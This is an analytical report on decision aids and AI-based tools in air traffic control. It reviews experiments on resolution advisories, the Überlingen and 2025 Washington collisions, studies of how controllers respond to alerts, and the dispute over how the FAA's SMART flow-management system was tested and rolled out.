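Experiments by Trapsilawati and colleagues address wrong advice more directly. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (2016), 24 participants handled either medium or heavy traffic, and each worked without an aid, with a reliable aid and with two versions of an unreliable one. This experiment is the closest to the example with C because the unreliable versions differed in how much time participants had before a secondary conflict.

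Participants performed better and had a lower workload with the aid than without it, even when it was unreliable. They trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much. Reported trust may therefore be a poor predictor of whether people will follow the next recommendation.

However, as with missed conflicts, the overall benefit does not show how well participants handled the aid's errors or how often they accepted a bad manoeuvre.

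*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a second source of information, a vertical display, would help controllers. A controller's radar screen is a map with altitudes written as numbers beside the aircraft. A vertical display adds a picture of the altitudes, so the controller can see which aircraft are at the same level or will pass through it.

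The resolution aid improved performance at resolving conflicts by 13.7% and reduced workload by 46.4%, compared with doing the task manually. The vertical display also reduced workload and made participants more aware of the traffic. When the aid first failed, this greater awareness offset the drop in performance by 30%. If that means participants recovered 30% of the lost performance, most of the loss remained.

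The large reduction in workload probably differs from the FAA's result because the comparisons were different. Controllers in the FAA trial always had software to detect conflicts and test their own solutions, so the recommendations saved them less work. Professional experience is a less likely explanation. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, found that the aid and the vertical display benefited both novices and professional controllers.

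### Explanation, acceptance and wrong advice

These experiments give little support to designers' common hope that explaining a recommendation will make controllers more willing to accept it. In MAHALO, the fuller displays had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, and the results leaned towards less favourable responses. In the earlier Swedish study, trainees also did not accept more of the advice when they used the display they found easier to understand.

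Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked by showing controllers where they disagreed with the recommendation. Once the MAHALO text stated how far apart the aircraft would pass, controllers could compare that distance with the one they preferred. For the 134-degree conflict in Italy, controllers who preferred a similar distance typically left it unchanged when they had the text, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. An explanation can therefore help people make an informed choice and still make them less likely to accept a recommendation.

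A higher or lower acceptance rate does not show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Suppose that 95 of 100 recommendations are good and 5 are bad, and that two explanations have the following effects. The percentages are invented.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| Explanation that helps people check | 80% | 20% | 77% |
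| Explanation that reassures people | 95% | 90% | 94.75% |

A designer who wanted the highest acceptance would choose the reassuring explanation, but it makes controllers accept far more bad advice. The explanation that helps them check the advice is safer in this respect, but it also leads them to reject more good advice. The resulting delay could matter in an urgent conflict.

The results of MAHALO and the Swedish study cannot show which kind of explanation their displays provided, because neither study was designed to include wrong advice. The FAA trial included some flawed advice but did not compare explanations. Trapsilawati and colleagues studied failures of the aid, and their 2021 result is the best evidence among these studies that a display can help when advice is wrong. But a vertical display shows the traffic, not the reasons for a recommendation, so the result is stronger support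 for giving controllers an independent way to check advice than for explaining the advice to them.

This difference matters in the example with C, where a text saying that A will pass 5.9 miles behind B would be accurate and would make the turn look safer. A diagram of safe headings would be no better if it used the same outdated altitude for C. Westin, Borst and Hilburn cite earlier research in which good explanations increased trust but also concealed the automation's errors. A vertical display that used the aircraft's reported altitudes would show A and C at the same level, which could prompt the controller to check the distance between them.

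Cocchioni and colleagues argue that explanation is most valuable when the controller and the aid disagree, and unnecessary when the aid is doing the right thing. But the controller still has to find out whether the aid is right, and may agree with it when it is wrong. A controller who likes to pass behind crossing traffic would agree with the turn towards C, so an aid that gave explanations only after a disagreement would give none. Cocchioni and colleagues also suggest that in urgent situations, the distance at which the aircraft will pass is enough information. For A and B that distance is a reassuring 5.9 miles, so the aid would also need to show how close A will come to any other aircraft, calculated from current radar tracks as well as flight plans.

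## What accidents, alert records and controllers' accounts show

As of early December 2026, no published official investigation appears to have attributed a loss of separation to a recommendation from an AI system. This is only weak evidence that such advice is safe, because controllers and traffic managers have received so little of it. Machine-learned advice for controllers is still being trialled, and the FAA's SMART has been in use only since September. Investigations are also slow. The German report on the Überlingen collision took 22 months and the American report on the 2025 Washington collision took about a year, so if a bad forecast had contributed to a serious incident this October, the final report would probably not be out yet.

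Investigators might also fail to trace some events back to a forecast. They start with the two aircraft and the controller, but the traffic manager may have accepted the forecast hours earlier in another building. Even the controller's workload is often unrecorded, as it was in most of the reports Blajev reviewed. To attribute an event to a flow-management aid, an investigator would need a record of its forecast and some idea of how much traffic the sector would have received without the aid.

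The available accident and alert records concern older automation, mainly alerts that follow fixed rules. They can still show what happens when a real controller's aid is missing, ignored or contradicted.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, because Germany had delegated that airspace to Switzerland. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), draws on flight recorders, radar data, radio recordings and four interviews with the controller.

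Two controllers were on the night shift, but one went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15 UTC, or 11:15 p.m. local time, a normal practice that managers had tolerated for years. By then, technicians had started work to reorganise the centre's sectors. At 21:13 they switched the remaining controller's workstation to a fallback mode, and by 21:18 they had cut it off from the main radar computer. It no longer showed the visual short-term conflict alert or automatically matched new radar targets to flight plans. The separation minimum rose from 5 miles to 7. After 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off, and the backup telephone system had a fault.

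The controller knew only part of this. A written notice mentioned the fallback mode but not the loss of the visual alert or the telephone shutdown, and neither controller had read it. The system manager briefed them orally but did not explain the effects of disconnecting the radar computer, and the controller remembered only later that the fallback mode had no visual alert. He first refused the telephone shutdown because he needed the lines, then agreed to it. Nobody told him that a second system manager and a coordinator were in the control room during the work, so he did not ask them for help.

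| Time (UTC) | Time to collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:29:50 | 5 min 42 s | The Boeing reached 36,000 feet. Its crew did not have to report this. |
| 21:30:11 | 5 min 21 s | The Tupolev's crew called Zurich, also at 36,000 feet. The aircraft were about 64 miles apart on crossing paths. |
| 21:33:24 | 2 min 8 s | A conflict alert went off in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring centre. Controllers there tried to phone Zurich eleven times without success. |
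| 21:33:49 | 1 min 43 s | The last moment at which a normal descent would have kept the aircraft separated passed. |
| 21:34:42 | 50 s | TCAS warned both crews of traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 s | The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 s | The aircraft lost separation. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. Both crews began to descend. |
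| 21:35:00 | 32 s | An audible conflict alert went off in Zurich. Nobody in the room heard it. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 s | The controller repeated his instruction and then gave the wrong position for the Boeing. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 s | The Boeing's crew reported a TCAS descent. The controller did not hear them. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collided. |

The controller had only three aircraft, so a flow-management aid that counted aircraft would have shown his airspace as almost empty. The third was an Airbus arriving late at Friedrichshafen, which he had to handle from the next workstation, on a different frequency and with a radar screen set to a different scale. He tried seven times to phone the airport about it. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, the Airbus crew was calling him on the other frequency. The BFU concluded that he could ordinarily have handled three aircraft safely,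 so his workload came mostly from the broken telephone and the two workstations.

The missing visual alert probably mattered a lot. It would have appeared on both of the controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision, roughly 47 seconds before the last chance for a normal descent. The BFU believed he could then have prevented the loss of separation. It cited a May 2001 incident, when the same controller was also working a sector alone, as an example of the alert's value.

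However, BFU did not list the missing alert as a cause. It argued that controllers must be able to work without one and that the fallback radar was good enough to operate safely. The immediate causes it identified were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. The deeper causes included inadequate night staffing and contradictory rules about TCAS. A control centre should be safe without its alerts, but that night the visual alert might have been the last practical chance to draw the controller's attention back to the two aircraft in time.

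It is harder to say whether he made an omission error. He may have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong, particularly if he had forgotten that the alert was off. But he was concentrating on the Airbus and might have missed the conflict even if he had never worked with an alert.

The technical work also removed the visual alert in Zurich and cut the telephone lines through which Karlsruhe tried to pass on its own alert. The main lines were working again at 21:34:37, but nobody had told the controller, and he left three calls from Karlsruhe unanswered. A safety calculation that treated the two alerts as independent would have underestimated the chance of losing both.

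### Two instructions that would each have worked

The Tupolev's crew gave too little weight to a correct automated instruction, which is the opposite of automation bias. According to a simulation by Eurocontrol, the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

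The crew had some reason to be unsure. Their operating manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, although it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The controller had already told them to descend, and they were starting to do so when TCAS told them to climb. He then repeated his instruction more urgently. BFU assumed they would have followed TCAS if he had not intervened beforehand.

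The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU thought it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. Each solution would have worked alone, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

The controller could not know what instructions TCAS had given the crews, because the equipment did not yet send them to the ground automatically. His radar display updated every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

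TCAS could reverse an instruction if a crew did the opposite, but the conditions for a reversal were not met while both aircraft were descending. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the instructions, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had complied.

A resolution aid for controllers could create a similar problem. Its recommended turn may be safe if the other aircraft continues as planned, but dangerous if its crew is already responding to TCAS. Testing the recommendation only against the original flight paths would not reveal this danger.

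The accident cannot show how often such contradictions occur or how much each missing protection raised the risk. Zurich had left one controller on duty during quiet nights for years, and the BFU investigated the night that ended in a collision. Estimating the risk would also require counts of the similar nights that passed safely and of those when a conflict was caught at the last moment.

### The Washington collision

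On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the tower controller received an automated warning 26 seconds before the collision.

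The problem had begun almost two minutes before the collision. The controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was near a bridge to the south and circling to land on runway 33, but the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which would make his crew responsible for seeing the jet and staying clear of it. The controller agreed. It was dark, and the jet was still 6.5 miles away, one of five airplanes approaching from the south.

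When the conflict alert went off, the controller heard a sound and "CA" flashed beside each aircraft on his display. He was talking with another helicopter at the time. Six seconds later, he asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight, and three seconds after that he told them to pass behind it. Someone in the Black Hawk pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it again.

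The alert stopped seven seconds before the aircraft collided and started again at impact. The jet's recorders show no reaction to the helicopter until about the last second, and the NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew never realised they were about to collide.

The conflict alert was correct, and the controller responded to it. The alert did not recommend a manoeuvre, so the accident was not a case of bad advice from software. The NTSB attributed it mainly to a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on evidence of the danger, and excessive reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's high workload and poor traffic information, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the helicopter to fly above the route's maximum altitude.

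The team failed, among other things, to issue a safety alert. Under FAA rules, a controller who recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close must warn the pilots at once and, if feasible, suggest a turn, climb or descent, ending with the word "immediately". The controller's question about the jet was much less urgent. The alert he received identified the aircraft involved, but he had to judge the severity himself.

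A resolution aid might have suggested a better instruction, but the controller would have had hardly any time to check it. In the trial by Cardosi and colleagues, controllers took an average of 28.6 seconds to evaluate a recommendation and complete the radio exchange. The comparison is loose because those controllers were handling en route traffic, but it suggests that an aid activated by this alert would have helped only if the controller had responded much faster than average or passed on its advice almost unchecked.

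The jet's TCAS gave its crew a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb, because the system does not give such instructions so close to the ground. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer version with a lower cut-off altitude reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%.

The case also shows why counts of losses of separation can miss a dangerous situation. Without visual separation, the two aircraft would have had to stay 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. The aircraft were closer than both limits when the controller asked about the jet. But visual separation has no minimum distance, so if they had narrowly missed each other, a record based on breaches of a fixed minimum might not have counted the encounter.

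### Traffic pressure and expectation in the tower

The controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, work that the tower could have divided between two people. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had 12 aircraft, including five helicopters, in the last 90 seconds before the collision. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), which presents the NTSB's findings on the tower staff's performance, reports that the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. The traffic became manageable when one or two helicopters left, then increased again about 90 seconds before the collision.

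Wilson also describes how routine success made the danger harder to see. Controllers at the airport often let helicopter pilots separate themselves from airplanes, and this usually worked, so the controller expected this crew to keep clear too. A long run of correct results from a conflict-detection aid can have the same effect.

In this case, pilots and controllers had both become used to the shortcut. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it. A few times in November 2024, FAA reviewers had also observed a Washington controller telling airliners that a helicopter had them in sight before its crew had said so. Although these messages came from people, they were misleading in much the same way as a forecast presented with false certainty.

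The flow of traffic was one reason the jet was on a path that crossed the helicopter route. The jet was heading for runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, to leave more room between arrivals for departing flights. Controllers often did this at busy times. They told the NTSB that airlines bunched flights around the end of one hour and the start of the next, which produced surges even when the two-hour total was within the limit. The NTSB listed the airport's unsustainable arrival rate and the airlines' scheduling among the contributing factors.

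Years before the FAA chose Washington to launch SMART, the centre that handles the airport's arrivals had received a tool called time-based flow management. It schedules when each aircraft should reach a given point, so that controllers can merge streams of traffic with more even spacing. The centre had kept the tool for 10 to 12 years and trained controllers to use it, but the FAA had never switched it on, citing budget constraints and other priorities. A manager at the centre testified that it would make the spacing more consistent.

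The NTSB recommended full use of the aid but did not name its absence as a cause. More even spacing might have made the switch to runway 33 unnecessary, or the controller might have switched runways anyway to fit in a departure. The accident is therefore better evidence that traffic pressure can reduce safety than that this aid would have prevented the collision. It also shows that leaving out a flow-management aid has its own risks, which a fair test of a new aid would need to include.

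### How controllers respond to real alerts

False and unnecessary alerts were common at the Washington tower. In the 30 minutes before the accident, an alert was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, although some of these transmissions picked up the same continuing alert. Recordings of the final 18 minutes show five separate activations. Controllers said they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths or for conflicts they had already dealt with.

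The NTSB worried that so many alerts might make controllers slower to respond to a critical one. It cited Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007), who examined 607 alerts from 5 en route centres and 17 facilities handling traffic near airports. Near airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of alerts, which is presumably the same finding as the 56% response rate cited by Verma and colleagues. None of the alerts without a response involved an operational error. In 67% of the cases where controllers did act, they had done so before the alert.

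If both percentages applied to the same alerts, only about 18% of alerts would have come before the controller acted and then been followed by a response. That would fit the estimate, which the NTSB also cited, that 81% to 87% of alerts were nuisance alerts. But a nuisance alert can be correct. If a controller has just told one aircraft to turn, the software may correctly calculate that the current tracks still lead to a loss of separation, but the controller will learn nothing new from the alert.

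In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested more directly whether false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones. They analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts at American en route centres and classified 45% as false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. If false alerts have this effect, the centres with more of them should also have had more missed or delayed responses to true alerts.

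Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves and treated the alert as a backup.

This study is better evidence about everyday work than an experiment in which students see dozens of scripted alerts in an hour. It also suggests that a fairly high rate of false alerts may do little harm, at least when controllers keep searching for conflicts on their own. But the study compared only a few centres, so it could have missed a modest effect, and en route controllers usually have more time than tower controllers.

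Radar tracks also do not record what a controller was thinking. If an aircraft turns ten seconds before an alert, the controller may have spotted the conflict or may have been putting the aircraft on its normal route. If nothing changes after an alert, the controller may have judged the alert harmless or not noticed it. Researchers would need to ask controllers soon afterwards, or record where they were looking, to tell which explanation is right.

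The Washington accident adds little support for the desensitisation theory. The controller reacted within six seconds, and part of that delay came from the exchange with another helicopter. The many earlier alerts may still have affected how he reacted. The tower's software uses three methods to detect conflicts but presents all alerts in the same way, whether the conflict is harmless or a collision is imminent, so an alert gives a controller little reason to go straight to an urgent instruction. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the display show how serious each conflict is.

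### How UK controllers learn which tools to trust

Interviews can supply some of the controllers' reasoning that is missing from radar records. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers at work in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also interviewed 12 controllers, as well as instructors at a training college, for an average of about an hour each. The research is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS and two research institutions are developing AI agents for air traffic control.

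One controller recalled a tool that could overload its user with warnings about an aircraft the controller wanted to climb. At least half of the conflicts it flagged were not real, and the controller had to become good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but that having been caught out before was a reason to watch it more closely in certain situations.

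These estimates do not necessarily conflict, even if both controllers meant the same tool, which Procter and Rouncefield do not name. A controller who thinks about everything the tool does, including the harmless pairs of aircraft it correctly does not flag, will give a much higher figure than one who thinks only about its warnings. Neither figure is a measured error rate, and "at least half" comes from one controller's memory, apparently of an earlier tool or version.

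Controllers do not trust a tool equally in all situations. They learn from experience and from colleagues where it tends to go wrong. British controllers work in watches, teams that work the same shift pattern, and members pass on tips and shortcuts. One controller said that watches differ in how they interpret information and use equipment. If so, a catch rate measured with one watch may not apply to another, even in the same centre.

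*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes in more detail how controllers check a doubtful result. Controllers learn to recognise unusual cases in which a tool is less dependable, use their understanding of how it works and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on a tool alone. The FAA's rule for oceanic traffic gives controllers less freedom to question a tool's result.

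The later paper also describes observations in two British operations rooms and seems to draw on the same fieldwork, so it does not independently confirm the earlier one. Its account of cross-checking is plausible, but comparing two tools helps only if they use different information. In Zurich, the controller's two screens showed the same two aircraft, but neither could display the visual alert.

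Procter and Rouncefield argue that AI tools need not be perfect to be useful, provided that controllers can recognise when to doubt them. The interviews suggest that experienced controllers try to do this, but cannot show how often they succeed, because controllers can describe the errors they caught, and perhaps a few that became embarrassing, but not those that nobody noticed. Without a recording, the controller in the FAA simulation who overlooked two correct alerts on the side screen might have remembered only a late descent.

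Interviews therefore cannot show what share of the aid's errors controllers catch. If 12 controllers each describe five errors they caught, their accounts might be exactly the same whether the aid made 60 errors and they caught all of them, or it made 600 and they caught 10%.

Procter and Rouncefield expect future controllers either to supervise an AI agent that runs the sector or to accept or reject its recommendations. In both cases, they want the agent to reveal enough about its behaviour for controllers to learn its limits, and they want controllers to keep doing some of the work by hand. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified for a sector. If hours spent supervising an agent counted towards that total, a controller could stay qualified with very little practice at finding conflicts unaided.

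## A flow-management aid in national use: the FAA's SMART system

The British controllers were talking about tools on their own screens, whereas SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is a tool that planners use to decide when flights should leave and which routes they should take. The people who have to cope with its mistakes usually have different jobs from the planners and often work in different buildings. The controller who receives the resulting traffic may never see the forecast behind it.

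SMART also seems to be the first AI-based aid of its kind in national use. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, knows of no other country with a working equivalent, although Eurocontrol is testing a system (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*).

### From 200 data streams to a local decision

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside the agency's existing traffic-management systems. SMART takes in about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and uses AI to predict where traffic will exceed what the airspace or an airport can handle. It then recommends routes and departure times. Staff already had access to this kind of information, but they often had to piece it together from numerous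 screens and spreadsheets, according to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the software contract.

*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens to a recommendation. Suppose storms are likely to block a busy route west of Washington at five o'clock, and SMART recommends sending eight flights further north. FAA specialists in Washington first look at the data, then forward the recommendation to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages the flow of traffic nationally. The Command Center sends it to the facilities that would handle the eight flights, and managers there decide whether to accept it. If they do, the flights get new routes, and the controllers along the way keep them separated from other aircraft.

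In Ortutay and Funk's account of the last step, the Command Center instead relays recommendations to controllers for consideration. Controllers would have to weigh a recommendation while separating aircraft, so they couldn't check it as carefully as managers could. Ryan's version is more detailed and fits better with a planning tool.

The time available for checking depends on the problem. The FAA expects the software to reveal some bottlenecks weeks or even months ahead, which leaves days to review a future timetable. But SMART also updates its forecasts and recommendations throughout the day. When a line of storms moves faster than expected, staff in three offices may have to decide within an hour or so. If each office took ten minutes and nobody refreshed the data, the local manager would be using a forecast half an hour old, which is a long delay when traffic managers normally look only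 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead.

### What the FAA means by a conflict

The FAA's fact sheet describes SMART as identifying "potential conflicts before they occur", a phrase several news organisations have repeated. This description sounds like what the conflict probe does.

The FAA mostly uses "conflict" to mean a problem with scheduling or traffic flow, rather than aircraft coming too close together. In the contract announcement, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford referred to thousands of "scheduling conflicts" that become delays, and the fact sheet mentions operational conflicts that may not become apparent until flights are at the gate or taxiing. If airlines schedule 40 landings in an hour at an airport that can take 32, that is a conflict in this sense, even if all the aircraft stay safely separated. The usual remedy is a later departure or a different route.

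The two meanings are connected, since a bad forecast can overload a sector and an overloaded controller can overlook an aircraft. Smoothing out peaks in traffic might therefore prevent some losses of separation. But the FAA says explicitly that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Its claim that SMART finds conflicts early does not show that the system finds pairs of aircraft on course to lose separation.

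### The rollout

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA announces its contract with Air Space Intelligence |
| 21 September | SMART goes into use around Washington's three main airports |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause it |
| 13 October | 23 House Democrats ask for a federal audit |
| 10 November | The FAA extends SMART to all 22 en route centres |
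| 13 November | A telecommunications failure halts departures nationwide |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for proof of validation by 30 November |

Air Space Intelligence had previously made AI software for airline dispatchers, including those at Alaska Airlines. Its 12-year, $875 million contract covers Flow Management Data and Services, a new data system for the Command Center, and SMART, which is an addition to that system. News reports often give the full amount as the price of SMART alone.

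Three days before the launch, Kavi and Demirjian (2026) reported in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* that the FAA expected to deploy the system nationwide by 2028. The FAA extended it to every centre less than two months later. The lawmakers who wrote on 9 October had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider use. That evaluation would have run until 20 December, but the FAA expanded the system's use nationwide on day 50.

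A reasonable explanation could be that the FAA is continuing the evaluation on a larger scale, or that the 2028 date refers to a finished system with functions that SMART does not have yet. However, Ryan reports that the FAA's announcement of the expansion did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

Even the full 90 days would have been a limited trial. Because it began in late September, it would have missed the summer thunderstorms, which are among the hardest conditions for American traffic managers. Washington's airspace is busy and complicated, but success there is weak evidence of how well the forecasts work in other places, such as Denver.

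### What 180 reroutes can show

The FAA announced on 10 November that SMART had helped find new routes for 180 flights, Ryan reports. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. One flight from Tampa to Dallas was 42 minutes shorter. Neither city is near Washington, so staff had apparently used SMART for traffic outside the Washington area before the national expansion.

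The savings total about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons of fuel, from fewer than four reroutes a day. That is a small sample for a national system, since more than 3,500 aircraft were in American airspace at once on the afternoon of 13 November.

These figures also measure efficiency, not safety. A reroute can save ten minutes and still add an aircraft to a crowded sector. Useful safety data would include how often traffic in a sector exceeded the forecast, and how often local managers declined a recommendation and why. Even if none of the 180 reroutes contributed to a loss of separation, the true rate could be as high as about one in 60, with 95% confidence, which is far above what any air traffic provider would accept.

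Some of the savings may come from reducing a safety margin. Ortutay and Funk cite a government fact sheet that says the FAA closes off storms in large rectangular blocks, although real storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through. SMART is supposed to help planners use those gaps. The blocks waste airspace, but the extra space also leaves room for forecast errors.

Suppose a gap between two storms is 50 miles wide at two o'clock, and the forecast shows it staying open all afternoon. But the gap narrows by 15 miles an hour, and pilots will not use one less than 20 miles wide, so it is too narrow after four. If planners have sent 12 evenly spaced flights towards it between 3:30 and 4:30, six arrive too late, and neighbouring sectors must absorb six extra aircraft in half an hour. Under a rectangular closure, all 12 would have taken the longer route from the start,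 and controllers along that route would have expected them.

An updated forecast could show this in time to turn some of the six flights earlier. The numbers are invented. Using the gap may well be the right choice on most days, but the ten minutes saved per flight look less impressive if planners are not told how likely the gap is to close.

### The dispute over testing

Airlines were uneasy before the launch. Politico's *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (2026) describes weeks of confusion over the FAA's vague account of its plans, and says the confusion eased when the agency chose a more modest start. In public, the airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, has strongly supported SMART.

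NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) includes a statement from the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, that it had taken no part in the system's design, testing or implementation and so could not yet judge the effect on controllers. In the same article, Dave Riley, a retired controller with more than 20 years at the FAA, played down the danger because controllers still separate the aircraft, but doubted that the tool would do much about the shortage of controllers.

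In its statement, the union stops short of opposing SMART. But controllers know which plans tend to go wrong in their own sectors, and the FAA designed SMART without that knowledge unless it consulted some of them separately.

Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, called on launch day for the FAA to suspend SMART at the Washington airports until it had established that the system was safe. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a later conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries.

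Other lawmakers asked for documents in their letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked whether the FAA had completed its usual safety-risk evaluation, whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date, and how accurate the AI models were in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation, and whether the Department of Transportation had classed SMART as high-impact AI, which federal rules require to be tested before deployment.

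The lawmakers had heard that some front-line staff learned of SMART's rollout only days beforehand, or not at all, and asked what training those staff had received. They also asked whether staff could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and whether anyone would record the override. Investigators would need such records to trace an event back to SMART.

The lawmakers cited Parasuraman and Manzey's review of complacency and automation bias to support their concern that overworked staff would rely too much on the software. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because many of the experiments in that field gave people seconds or minutes to react to equipment, whereas a planner may have an hour or more.

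The request for an audit went to the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. The 23 House Democrats who made it feared that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026). Chatbots sometimes invent facts, and a planner might reroute traffic because of an invented runway closure.

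It is unclear whether SMART can fail in this way. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story, describes SMART's predictive analytics, data visualisations and scheduling recommendations, and reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI". The lawmakers' October questions included which models it uses. A plain forecasting model is unlikely to make up a closure, but it could miss a real one or predict 38 flights when there are 50. Planners might find those errors just as hard to notice, so the "dumb AI" label is not very reassuring.

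After the national expansion, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen objected to what they called the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and how air traffic control would keep running if it failed. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, adds that they raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. No public evidence settles these allegations. If they are true, the retaliation would be unfair to the employees and would also weaken the safety case, because the FAA depends on its staff to report errors in a new tool.

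The FAA says that specialists review SMART's recommendations before passing them on, that local managers decide whether to use them, and that the software does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is a good response to the fear that AI will take control of aircraft, but it doesn't address how accurate the forecasts are or how often reviewers catch a bad one.

The description "largely untested" may also be unfair, because the FAA and Air Space Intelligence could have run tests that they have not published, and airlines already use some of the company's technology. But the lawmakers said on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information proving that SMART had been properly validated. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters and promised to respond to the lawmakers directly. As of early December, no reply or decision on the audit appears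 to be public, although the FAA may have answered privately.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures nationwide from about 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, with exceptions for medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement. Radar data and communications with aircraft had become inconsistent. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in ageing telecommunications equipment. CBS News (2026), in *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, cites sources who said that a network update had led to a reboot, a crash and the outage.

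The timing made people suspect SMART. Duffy said that evening that there was "no possible way" it had affected what happened, because it is not connected to ERAM or to STARS, the system controllers use for traffic near airports. This was a strong claim while the underlying cause was still under investigation. Being separate from those two systems would not by itself rule out an indirect effect, such as extra load on a shared network. But no evidence made public so far implicates SMART. The FAA has since ruled it out as a contributor, Air Space Intelligence also denies any link, and an overloaded network is enough to explain what happened.

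The outage illustrates why the lawmakers asked about degraded data. Keeping SMART separate from ERAM and STARS stops its errors from reaching the controller's radar display directly, but it does not protect SMART from errors in the data it receives. SMART builds on the Flow Management system, which uses real-time position updates to estimate traffic. If some positions are missing or old, the forecast for a sector could be too low.

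Traffic also stops following the plan during such a failure. Airlines and controllers had diverted at least 827 flights by 7:05 p.m., and a forecast made at 3:00 could not have included those diversions. Planners would need to know quickly to disregard that forecast.

### Which routes to a loss of separation remain open

Traffic managers worked from imperfect forecasts long before SMART, so its errors should be compared with the ones they made without it. If SMART predicts crowded sectors earlier and more accurately, it should prevent some overloads. The FAA has not published figures showing whether it does.

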